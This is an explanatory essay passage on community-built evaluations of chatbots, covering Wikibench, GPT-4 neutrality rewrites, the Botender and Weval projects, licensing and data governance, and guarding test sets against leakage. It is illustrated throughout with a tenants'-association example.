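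Wikibench keeps two kinds of label for each Wikipedia edit. Each editor can give the edit an individual label, which nobody else can change. The edit also has a "primary" label, meant to express what the group has agreed. The primary label starts as a copy of the first individual label, and any editor can change it. The system then notifies the earlier labellers, who can argue about the change on a discussion page. It never sets the primary label by counting votes, because Wikipedia's principle is that "polling is not a substitute for discussion".

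Twelve editors used Wikibench for a week and labelled 757 edits. Kuo and colleagues asked for at least ten labels a day on five days, and half of the editors contributed more than three times that minimum. Still, two or more people labelled only 57% of the edits. On the other 325 or so, the "agreed" label is one editor's opinion, much as it would have been on Wikilabels.

Kuo and colleagues tested whether discussion improved the labels by having the editors use Wikibench to relabel 90 edits that already had labels from Wikilabels. The two sets differed on 33 edits. Five other editors, who had not seen either set of labels, discussed those 33 on an ordinary wiki page until they reached a consensus. Their consensus matched the Wikibench labels more often than the Wikilabels ones.

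This evidence is modest because the sample is small and the five editors, who had all signed up for or shown interest in the main study, may resemble its participants. Still, the result suggests that separate groups of editors who discuss a case tend to reach the same judgement, as one would hope of a community's considered view. It also suggests that most items don't need discussion, since the lone labeller and the group had agreed on 57 of the 90.

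The new labels changed which of two models looked better. ORES, the older model, was trained on editors' judgements of damage. Revert-Risk, its intended replacement, was trained on which edits other people had undone. Kuo and colleagues compared the two by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen damaging edit a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the new labels, ORES scored 0.84 and Revert-Risk 0.79. The developers' test, which counted an edit as bad if someone had undone it, had put Revert-Risk ahead in almost all scenarios.

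People undo edits for many reasons besides damage. In one case, a vandal kept restoring vandalism that an editor was removing. Revert-Risk flagged the editor's good edit, while ORES and the Wikibench editors rated it harmless. A company that sells the tenants a chatbot could make the same mistake by counting a question as resolved whenever the tenant doesn't write again, because some of those tenants will have given up.

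With 757 edits, the sampling error on each AUC is about 0.03 in either direction, so the gap of 0.05 is probably not due to chance. But ORES had an advantage because it had learned from editors' answers to the same question. Patrolling editors also chose which edits to label from those they came across, and the participants added a statement that the set doesn't represent all edits. Kuo and colleagues call the comparison preliminary.

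They also plotted every edit with more than one label on a map, with disagreement along one axis and the share of low-confidence labels along the other. The corners of the map mean different things:

| | Editors mostly agree | Editors disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly confident** | A clear case | A real difference of opinion |
| **Mostly unsure** | A borderline case that people happen to see alike | An ambiguous case |

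Most edits were clear cases. In one case, confident editors disagreed about an edit that split a link in two. Some thought it broke the style guide, while others thought it made the sentence easier to read and pointed out that the guide wasn't strictly mandatory. More discussion might settle an ambiguous edit but probably not this one, yet a majority label would have recorded both in the same way.

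Discussion can also distort judges' verdicts. Wikibench shows who gave which label, and one participant worried that if the "big guys" went one way, "maybe the small guys will follow". In the association, a chair of fifteen years might have that influence. Judges could write down their verdicts before the discussion, and the committee could keep these alongside the agreed verdict. Members could then see whether the chair's view won every discussion that began with most judges against it.

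### Neutral according to whom?

Outsiders' views deserve more weight on Wikipedia's neutrality rule, because the encyclopedia is written for them. The rule tells editors, among other things, not to state opinions or seriously contested claims as facts. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the rule and the original versions of sentences that editors had rewritten for breaking it, and asked the model to rewrite them.

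GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones the editors had cut. The editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 added more than it removed. For example, one sentence began with "Unfortunately" and said that people on Java rarely use a certain language. The editor edited only that word, but one of GPT-4's versions also added that the language's decline reflected "changes in linguistic preferences".

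Ashkinaze and colleagues then showed 147 US crowdworkers an original sentence with two rewrites, one by an editor and one by GPT-4, without saying which was which. The crowdworkers picked GPT-4's rewrite as more neutral about 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time.

No editors took part in that vote. The study's only evidence of their preferences is the rewrites they had made, each by one person at one time, so it doesn't show that editors would reject GPT-4's versions. A blind vote by experienced editors on the same sentences could test whether they do, though Ashkinaze and colleagues say such a panel is hard to recruit.

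The crowdworkers may also have favoured GPT-4's edits because GPT-4 corrected grammar and smoothed the style, and a smooth sentence can easily sound impartial. But in some cases GPT-4 seems to have applied the rule better than the human editors. For example, it removed the word "gimmick" from a passage about a wrestler, where an editor had left it in.

When asked only whether a sentence was biased or neutral, the three models in the study were right at most 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ChatGPT 3.5, when given no examples, labelled 83% of the sentences biased. Newer models may do better, but the crowd's preference for polished text is less likely to have changed.

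Researchers later asked editors directly. Editors in *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) said text from language models often broke the rules on neutrality, verifiable sources and original research, and they rewrote it heavily before using it. *Editorial Alignment* (2026) reports workshops in which encyclopedia editors assessed a chatbot's answers and objected that it put its conclusion last. Asked about train departures, it described the stations' geography and history before mentioning that it wasn't suited to the question. The editors wanted the conclusion first partly to help readers who struggle with long texts, so they were judging for the public as well as for themselves.

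Experience also matters within the community. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of Korean Wikipedia, cites research in which experienced editors used their unwritten knowledge of Wikipedia's norms to check a model's text, while newcomers had to make the same judgements without that knowledge. Newcomers relying on the policy page are in much the same position as crowdworkers who have just read an introduction to neutral language.

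The crowdworkers were in effect judging whether the writing sounded neutral to the public, while the editors were judging whether it fit the way Wikipedia applies its policy. Both questions are worth asking, and an audit can report both answers as long as it doesn't average them. If strangers find a reply neighbourly and members of the tenants' association don't, the strangers' ratings help show how the association comes across to newcomers, but not whether the reply follows the rule.

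### Why they disagree, and what to do about it

A disagreement between members and outsiders can have at least four causes, and each needs a different response.

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is unclear | Both sides quote the same words and read them differently | Rewrite the rule, then judge the replies again |
| The outsider lacks knowledge | A member can name a fact that the outsider didn't have | Keep the member's verdict and add the fact to the instructions |
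| Members are split | Members disagree with one another, whatever the outsiders think | Report the split |
| The outsider sees a harm that the rule omits | Both sides agree on what the rule says, but the outsider still objects | Score the harm separately |

Early in their week with Wikibench, two editors gave opposite labels to an edit that added links to a passage that already had too many. Others joined in, and they agreed about the links but not about what "damaging" meant. One of them opened a general discussion, and the group rewrote the definition, which had been little more than a statement that the label shows whether an edit causes damage. Under the new definition, an edit is constructive if it improves the article, and an edit that makes the article neither better nor worse is not damaging.

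The dispute over the heating reply is of this kind. The committee's finished criterion lists "This could put your tenancy at risk" as a reply that just fails, so the seven strangers would now fail it too. Nobody overruled them, because they had applied the draft as written and it left out what the members meant.

One Wikibench editor lacked the knowledge to judge a photograph of a coffee product from Southeast Asia. The editor couldn't see why adding the picture counted as damage until a colleague in Singapore left a note. The picture showed a company's logo, which made it a copyright violation. Both were experienced Wikipedians, but one was an outsider on this subject. In the tenants' case, an outside annotator might approve a reply that sends a tenant to the estate office, while members know that the office closed in the spring. The members' verdict stands, and the instructions should then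 mention the closure so that the next outside annotator judges correctly.

Community members can also learn from outsiders. One participant in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), from an autism community, said that the annotations defined language that "always bothered me, but I couldn't explain why". A member's verdict should stand when the member knows something the outsider doesn't, not simply because they belong to the community.

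When members themselves are split, no expert or larger panel can find the right answer, because the community doesn't have one yet. Suppose nine members judge the 31 replies under a rule on which they differ. All nine fail 10 replies and pass 17, but they split on the other 4. The committee can report a failure rate of 32% to 45%, depending on how it counts those four, and list the votes on each. A model judge shouldn't lose marks for either verdict on those four. If the same members are in the minority each time, they may share a reason, like the deaf tenants who need a text number, and the committee should ask them about it.

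The remaining cause is a harm that the rule doesn't cover. Suppose a reply names the risk of eviction and then advises the tenant to change the locks to keep the landlord out. It passes the rent rule, but a housing lawyer on the panel objects that the advice could land the tenant in court. Failing the reply on the rent rule would make the rule's failure rate meaningless, but dropping the objection would hide a real problem. The lawyer's finding belongs in a separate harm score, like the one suggested for the opioid audit, and the committee can decide at its next meeting whether to write a new rule.

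A separate score also protects the community if the outsider is wrong. In the study of ableist language, a Deaf participant complained that the approach treated disabled people "as victims that need saving", and participants from a mental health community feared that it would sanitise their language too much. Disputes like the earlier one over the word "clean" are partly of this kind. If outsiders could fail a response over each such objection, they would in effect be rewriting the community's rules.

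A weakness of the scheme is that somebody has to decide which cause applies. If researchers sort the disagreements, they could attribute every inconvenient verdict from a member to an unclear rule, while a committee could attribute every outside complaint to ignorance. It would help to have one person from each side write down the cause separately before they compare, and to publish the number of cases on which they couldn't agree. If that number is large, the four categories have not helped much, and readers should see both sets of verdicts in full.

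### Should the community always have the last word?

There is a strong case for giving members the last word on what their rule means. They wrote it, know its purpose, and live with the results. An outsider who overrules them on what counts as naming the risk is testing the chatbot against a different rule. Outsiders also cannot claim to be better at recognising harm, since the crowdworkers in the study by Suvarna and colleagues often saw harm where members saw none.

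Community members can still be wrong about facts. One of the Wikipedia sentences said that a clinic offering herbal medicine "can treat" many conditions, and an editor changed this to "treats". GPT-4's versions said that the clinic "claims to treat" conditions or only provides services for them. The editor's version made a stronger claim, which was worse by the policy's own wording. Correcting it doesn't override the community's authority, because the correction applies the community's own rule, and other editors would probably accept it once somebody pointed it out.

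In the tenants' case, suppose a chatbot tells a member she has 28 days to answer her court papers when the papers say 14. If three members judge that deadline accurate, they are wrong even though they agree, and someone should show them the papers and ask again. If the criterion is only whether the reply names the risk of eviction, the error doesn't affect their verdict. The wrong deadline is judged under accuracy, where the lawyer's verdict counts.

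Danger to users is a harder case because the rule itself may cause it. Gerard and Volkova, for example, applied their method to eating-disorder support spaces, where a reply that members accept isn't necessarily safe. In an invented example, such a forum might adopt the rule "Never tell a member to see a doctor" because most of its members have had years of lectures from people who didn't listen. A member writes that she has fainted twice this week. The chatbot answers warmly and doesn't mention medical help.

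The members are right that the reply complies with their rule, even if a clinician says otherwise. But compliance doesn't make the reply safe, so the clinician's finding should appear alongside the compliance rate. Whoever runs the chatbot should not let it send that reply, however the forum voted. The people most at risk may not have voted at all, since new members are bound by rules written before they joined.

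One objection is that outsiders have often used "danger" as an excuse to take over. People who use drugs exchange practical advice that many outsiders would consider reckless but that may keep some of them alive. Too much caution can also do harm, as the opioid audit found. The standard for a finding of danger should therefore be high. Whoever makes one should have relevant training, name the specific harm, explain how it would happen and give evidence, and the community should be able to publish a reply. "A person who has fainted twice and isn't eating may need urgent care" would meet this standard, but it would exclude "I would be uncomfortable if my patients read this."

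The usual argument for the members' authority counts against them when a reply harms people outside the community. Suppose the association adopts the rule "Help members report illegal subletting". A member asks how to report the family upstairs, who rent their flat from another tenant without the landlord's permission, and the chatbot gives her the form and the address. The reply follows the rule and satisfies every member of the committee, but the family may lose their home.

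If people who bear a harm are usually best placed to recognise it, then the family are the insiders on this question and the tenants' association is the outside annotator. Its members are liable to miss the harm, as the crowdworkers did with posts about Asian people. A statistical model of the raters wouldn't help much either, because Fleisig and colleagues expect theirs to do poorly on statements that set one group's interests against another's.

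But non-members can't have a veto. The landlord is also a non-member, and he loses money whenever the chatbot helps a tenant claim for repairs, so his lawyer could object to nearly every useful reply in the audit. When an outsider objects, the audit should examine the harm and record who would suffer it and how badly. The decision on whether the harm is justified belongs to someone on neither side, such as a housing charity that advises both tenants and subtenants, or in the end a court.

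## What does the community own once the evaluation exists?

The tenants' association now has its rules, a set of criteria, 200 test messages, the verdicts on the replies and a prompt for the model judge. Suppose the company that supplies its chatbot asks for a copy of everything. The committee would share the rent rule, because it wants the chatbot to follow it. It might withhold the test messages, because the company could adjust the chatbot until it passes those 200 and still leave the next tenant without a warning. But if the company runs the test on its own servers, it already has the messages.

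### What there is to own

An evaluation consists of several materials:

- the rule text, with the criteria derived from it
- the test prompts
- the verdicts and the judges' notes
- the judge prompt, if a model gives verdicts
- the results, meaning the counts and rates

People can also hold four powers over the evaluation: to revise it, to publish it, to withdraw material from it, and to act on a failing result. Different people can hold each power. In the tenants' case, perhaps a member wrote the message about the broken boiler, the committee wrote the criterion, and a volunteer's nephew wrote the judge prompt, while the company stores the replies. The committee can then change the rule at any meeting, but it can't rerun the test if the only copy of the prompt is on the nephew's laptop.

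The power to act on the results matters most to someone who needs advice. When 12 of 31 replies leave out the eviction warning, the committee can publish that figure, but only the company can change the chatbot's instructions unless the contract gives the committee access to them.

### Who holds what in seven projects

Six of the projects below have come up already. The seventh is *Botender* (Kuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system that lets members of a Discord server design their own chatbot. In the tables, "unclear" marks a point that a contributor would have to ask about.

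| Project | Who made the criteria | Who supplied the test items | Who gave the verdicts | Who wrote the judge prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikibench | Editors defined the labels | Editors chose public edits | Editors | Nobody: people judged |
| Samiksha | Researchers, after interviewing organisations | Paid workers | Paid workers and two models | Researchers |
| CoVal | Participants, with ready-made criteria added | OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear |
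| Weval | The contributor | The contributor | Unclear | Unclear |
| MonitrLLM | Users judged by their own goals; researchers set the form | Users | Users, then two researchers | Nobody: people judged |
| Botender | Members wrote the bot's instructions | Mostly a model; members chose which to keep | Members | Nobody: people judged |
| Subreddit audit | Communities for six norms, researchers for fifteen | Forum members, who were asking for help | Llama-3 | Researchers |

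| Project | Who can revise the test | Who publishes it | Who can withdraw material | Who can act on a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikibench | Any Wikipedian | Public from the start | Unclear | The Wikimedia Foundation, for its model |
| Samiksha | The research partners | The research partners | Unclear | Model developers; organisations, for their own chatbots |
| CoVal | OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI |
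| Weval | Unclear | CIP | Unclear | Model developers |
| MonitrLLM | Whoever runs a copy | The researchers | Each user, for their own reports | OpenAI |
| Botender | Members whom the admins admit | Visible within the server | The same members | The same members, by vote |
| Subreddit audit | The researchers | The researchers | Unclear | Moderators, for posts; OpenAI, for GPT-4 |

In most of these projects, people from the community supplied material and someone else kept the power to act. Samiksha is nearly an exception, because most of the organisations that Hamna and colleagues interviewed could change their own chatbots. But the test measured three general models, so an organisation couldn't learn from a bad result what to fix in its own chatbot.

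The subreddits' position is weaker. Moderators can remove a chatbot's reply and use the list of norms, which Mittal and colleagues offer as a resource for moderators and newcomers, but they can't change GPT-4. The test prompts came from posts that people had written years earlier to ask one another for help.

In the CoVal post, Hitzig and colleagues print a note below each example saying that the criteria are the participants' views, not OpenAI's, and they add that some criteria may conflict with OpenAI's own higher-level principles. The participants therefore have no promise that OpenAI will act on a low score. They also aren't told who or what decides whether an answer meets a criterion.

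MonitrLLM gives individuals more control. Users can delete their reports, because Ojewale and colleagues think that consent to share a conversation has to continue after sign-up. The system recognises users by an identifier stored in their browser, so a student who uninstalled the extension would probably lose the easy way to delete reports. The students made no decisions as a group. Ojewale and colleagues write that a community needs clear ownership of the data and the standing to act on it, and that free software does not provide either.

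Wikibench gives its community the most control over the test. Under the older Wikilabels system, contributors could see only the labels they had made. Editors told Kuo and colleagues that they wanted everything in one public place so that they could, as one put it, "make decisions together about whether we want this". The Wikibench team based its approach partly on community archives, such as the Working Class Movement Library, where the people a collection is about also build it. But Wikibench's pages sat in one researcher's personal test area on Wikipedia, and the foundation that develops the replacement model had not committed to using the labels.

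### Weval: a test in a public library

On Weval, the Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP) testing platform, a contributor describes situations from their own work and lists what a good answer should do. In one of CIP's examples, a psychiatrist might list psychological triggers that a model should watch for. Weval then runs the test on the most popular language models, and CIP adds it to a library that anyone can browse.

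Each test is a "blueprint", which CIP says contains a rubric, prompt templates and validation protocols. Writing these down matters because small details can change a score, including the wording of a prompt, the randomness setting and even the numbering style in a list. If two groups test the same rule with different settings, they can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or the tests.

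The tenants could turn their rent criterion into a blueprint in an afternoon. They would learn how the big models handle a question about withholding rent, which would help them choose a supplier. Their own chatbot could still behave differently, because it also follows the supplier's instructions and may look up the association's documents.

CIP combines the blueprints into composite leaderboards because, it argues, developers can dismiss one local test but not hundreds. This is reasonable, but the rent rule becomes one entry among many in a composite, and a model could rank first while failing it. The tenants would have to send people to their own page in the library instead of the leaderboard.

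On its website, the Collective Intelligence Project compares Weval with Wikipedia. Anyone may contribute to either and read it. On Wikipedia, though, readers can also change an entry, see who changed it and argue about it. CIP's published descriptions don't cover who may edit or remove a blueprint, or what licence applies to it. CIP calls the library "living", which suggests that it repeats the tests as models change, but it gives no timetable. A committee should settle these points before contributing, particularly removal. If the association changes the rent rule next year, Weval could go on grading models against the old one.

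### Botender: a bot that members can change

Botender helps a group decide how its own chatbot should behave, and the tests are part of that decision. It doesn't produce a public score. An administrator installs it on a Discord server and chooses which members may work on it.

The bot has a list of tasks, each with a trigger that describes when the bot should respond and an action that describes what it should do. In one server, the trigger was angry or aggressive language, and the action was to talk like an old-time cowboy calming his horse. To change or add a task, a member writes a proposal. The other members see how the changed bot would answer various messages, and vote each answer up or down. They can edit the proposal, discuss it in a linked thread and look through its history. After three votes in favour, anyone in the group can put the change into effect, though a group can set a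 different number.

Botender requires members to judge at least one answer before saving an edit, and at least one before voting to deploy, so that they look at the bot's behaviour and not only at the wording. It also reruns all the saved messages after each edit, so members can see whether fixing one problem has brought back another.

A language model writes most of the test messages. The system looks for three weaknesses in a task: vague wording, wording that is too narrow, and possible harm to the group as a whole. "Inappropriate language" is vague, for example, and a list of banned words is too narrow because people can use the same words innocently. For each weakness, the system uses one prompt to find the risky phrase, another to write a message that might expose the weakness, and a third to check whether the bot's answer reveals it. It then picks five cases to show.

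Kuo and colleagues first tested these cases on 90 people recruited online, who each compared five of them with five ordinary test cases for the same bot. Most thought Botender's set better revealed ways to improve the instructions. Ratings of individual cases differed less. Botender's cases averaged 4.1 against 3.5 on that question, and 3.9 against 3.2 on whether people might disagree about the answer. These raters had experience of online groups but weren't members of the groups in question, so they could only guess what a group would argue about.

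Six Discord groups then used the system for five days. They included a group of close friends, the fans of a country band, a research laboratory and a student society. The 31 participants wrote 137 proposals, saved 800 test cases and put 69 tasks into effect. Botender generated 95% of the saved cases. When members edited a proposal, they were responding to a specific case 59% of the time and to a general issue 37% of the time.

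Some of the test cases changed groups' decisions. One group hesitated over a joke bot that "gaslights" people once it saw that the bot's answers dismissed people's feelings. Another had doubts about a task that mentioned religion, but approved it after seeing that the test answers were respectful. Participants agreed strongly that the bot reflected their community (6.1 out of 7), and 30 of the 31 wanted to keep using it.

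These are encouraging results for a week's work, but they come from people who designed the bot and received $100 each. The study required every participant to create or edit a proposal each day, so it can't show how many would have done so without that requirement. Other server members took no part, and nobody asked them what they thought. All five members of the smallest server helped, but only six of 429 did in the largest, where three votes, or 0.7% of the membership, could change the bot for everyone.

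This risk is familiar from Wikipedia, where technically skilled editors built bots to undo vandalism, and the bots also discouraged newcomers. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that software can't remove a group's existing power relations. The only participant who didn't want to continue was an administrator who thought they should be able to delete a task without a vote. Botender would allow this, since a group can lower the threshold to one vote and restrict editing to one person.

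The groups also depended on others for the technology. The bot runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the website and the program that listens for messages run on commercial hosting services. If OpenAI withdrew the model, the answers could change without any vote. The code is public, so a group with a capable member could run its own copy, but few fan clubs have such a member. The cowboy is easy to replace, but the saved cases and votes record what the group has agreed about its bot, so members would be wise to keep their own copy of them.

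### What the law and licences can enforce

Copyright protects the wording of a rule but not the idea behind it, so a community can't use copyright to own a norm. The association could object if a company copied its instructions and example replies word for word, but it couldn't stop the company from writing its own test of whether a chatbot mentions eviction. A single short rule may not qualify for protection. This hardly harms the tenants, who would be pleased to see every housing chatbot give the warning.

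The association may not hold the copyright in its test, because each message belongs to the member who wrote it unless that member has agreed otherwise in writing. An informal group such as a subreddit often has no legal existence, so it can't own anything or sue anyone. Unlike invented messages, members' messages may also contain personal details, and data protection law in many countries gives individuals rights over those details that a committee can't sign away.

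An open licence gives everyone permission in advance. Under the Creative Commons Attribution licence, for example, anyone can copy, change and sell the material if they credit the source. The association couldn't require approval for each use. It could stop offering the file, but people who already had copies could go on using them. The licence doesn't let users imply that the author endorses them, so the association could object if a company's brochure used its name that way. Wikipedia's text is also under a Creative Commons licence, so outsiders can reuse what editors write on Wikibench's pages without asking them.

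Other approaches start from the community's authority. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019 for data about Indigenous peoples, their lands and their cultures. In an evaluation, collective benefit would mean that the community gets the results in a form it can use. Authority to control would mean that the community decides who runs the test and why. Responsibility would require the people running it to show how their use of the data supports the community, and ethics would require them to weigh harms from the community's point of view, including harms from later uses.

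CARE is based on Indigenous peoples' rights to govern themselves. A tenants' association doesn't have those rights, but it can still ask the questions CARE raises. The principles aren't law, but a funder, university or archive can enforce them by making them a condition of its support.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, went further with its own licence. It had collected recordings of people speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language, to build speech recognition. Its Kaitiakitanga licence is named after a Māori concept of guardianship. Te Hiku acts as the guardian of the recordings, decides who may use them, and expects the benefits to return to Māori. It chose this approach partly because it believes open release mostly helps those who already have the money and computers to exploit the data.

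A test set could carry similar terms. The association might let a supplier run the messages but not train on them, require it to send back every result, and end its access if it breaks the terms. Courts have rarely interpreted licences like this, and a licence only helps if the holder can find out about a breach.

| Tool | What the association could enforce | What it couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Stop others copying its instructions and examples | Stop others testing the same rule in their own words |
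| Open licence | Require credit and forbid implied endorsement | Choose the users or call back copies |
| CARE principles | Nothing alone; a funder or partner can make them binding | Bind a company that never agreed to them |
| Guardianship licence | Limit the purposes, ban training and demand the results | Bind people who never accepted it, or detect a breach |

A licence also offers less protection against training than it seems to, because countries differ on whether a developer needs permission to train a model on text it can lawfully read. Where no permission is needed, the terms of a copyright licence have little force. A contract that the supplier signs before it receives the file is much stronger. The tenants already have a contract with their supplier, so adding a page to it would probably protect them better than any licence.

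### Publish the tests or keep them back?

Everyone who wants better chatbots should want developers to learn the rule. But if a developer trains on the test messages, the score can rise while the answers other tenants get stay as bad as before. Researchers call this test leakage. It can happen by accident when a company collects text from the web that includes a published test.

The association can check whether its test messages have leaked into the chatbot's training by publishing only half of them. Suppose it writes 200 messages that each mention a legal deadline, publishes a random 100 and keeps the rest private. At first the chatbot gives the advice line's number in reply to 80 of the published messages and 79 of the private ones. After an update, it does so for 96 and 81. The chatbot has barely improved on the private messages, so the company has probably trained on the published ones.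 A gap of five points would mean little, because chance alone often produces one that large with 100 messages in each half.

The private test messages don't stay private for long, because the association has to send them to the chatbot and the supplier then has a record of them. The contract should therefore ban training on them. Replacing the messages regularly also helps. This is easier for Wikipedia's editors, because new edits arrive all day and the labels can come from their current work. The tenants have to write new messages or ask members for recent ones, and could publish the old set after each round.

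Keeping tests private also makes the results harder to check. If the committee announces that the chatbot failed 40 private messages, the supplier can't check whether the messages were fair, and members can't check whether the committee acted fairly. A committee that chose the chatbot might also be tempted to drop awkward cases. To address this, the committee could let a housing charity hold the messages and inspect the verdicts. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anybody alters a word, before the test. When the committee releases the messages later, anyone can confirm that nothing has changed.

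Hitzig and colleagues warn that people may read CoVal scores as a measure of quality or as an endorsement of the views behind them. The tenants face a similar risk if an advertisement quotes the 94% compliance rate for the rent rule and leaves out the 39% failure rate among replies that mentioned withholding rent. The association's agreement with the supplier could require anyone who quotes a result to give both numbers, the date and the chatbot's version.

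On balance, a community does best to publish its rules, criteria and judge prompt, with a few example messages, and to keep private the messages it still uses for testing. Members and developers need to be able to debate the criteria, and publishing them lets anyone dispute what the test measures without showing the developer the test messages.

### Participation without power

A harsher criticism is that these projects get communities to work for technology companies. Sloane, Moss and colleagues make the general case in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022). They point out that machine learning already depends on a great deal of participation, much of it unrecognised, from people who label images or prove to a website that they are human. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. A short consultation can make a system look legitimate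 without changing who makes the decisions. They call for lasting relationships in which people share power.

The criticism applies to Weval with some force. CIP asks doctors and teachers for their expertise and says that developers can use the results for targeted improvements. A company thus learns its model's weaknesses for free, while contributors gain influence only if the company chooses to respond. CIP's articles about Weval don't give an example of a developer that did.

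Paying people answers only half of the objection. Samiksha's workers received a fee for each task, but they couldn't change the four dimensions on which they scored the answers. Some Wikibench editors turned down the fee because they saw the work as part of their volunteering, and they rewrote the definition of damage. Few people would call them exploited. The posters in the subreddit audit were not paid and had no say, though Mittal and colleagues were at least trying to protect people like them.

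The case for openness is also strong. A small charity can't afford to test twenty models, but it can use others' results from a shared library. Outsiders can catch mistakes in an open test. A community with no bargaining power gains little by withholding its material, since a company can ignore a test it never sees. Wikipedia's editors asked for public data so that they could compare findings. A doctor who contributes a test may only want a better tool, and if so, the company's gain doesn't harm her.

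Much depends on whether the community can act on the results. Editors who already run their encyclopedia lose little by publishing their labels. A patient group that hands its members' questions to a developer gives up its only leverage, so it should agree on terms first. For the tenants, the most useful term would require the supplier to respond to the results. For example, if more than one in twenty replies that suggest withholding rent leave out the warning, the supplier would have two weeks to fix the fault or stop the chatbot from discussing rent. The association would then rerun the test with new messages.

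If the supplier refuses, the association can still publish its figures and cancel the contract. The moderators of a recovery forum don't have that option with GPT-4, because members can paste in its replies from anywhere. A patient also can't easily give up a chatbot that has replaced her clinic's telephone line. The clinic holds the contract, so it would have to insist on the duty to respond.
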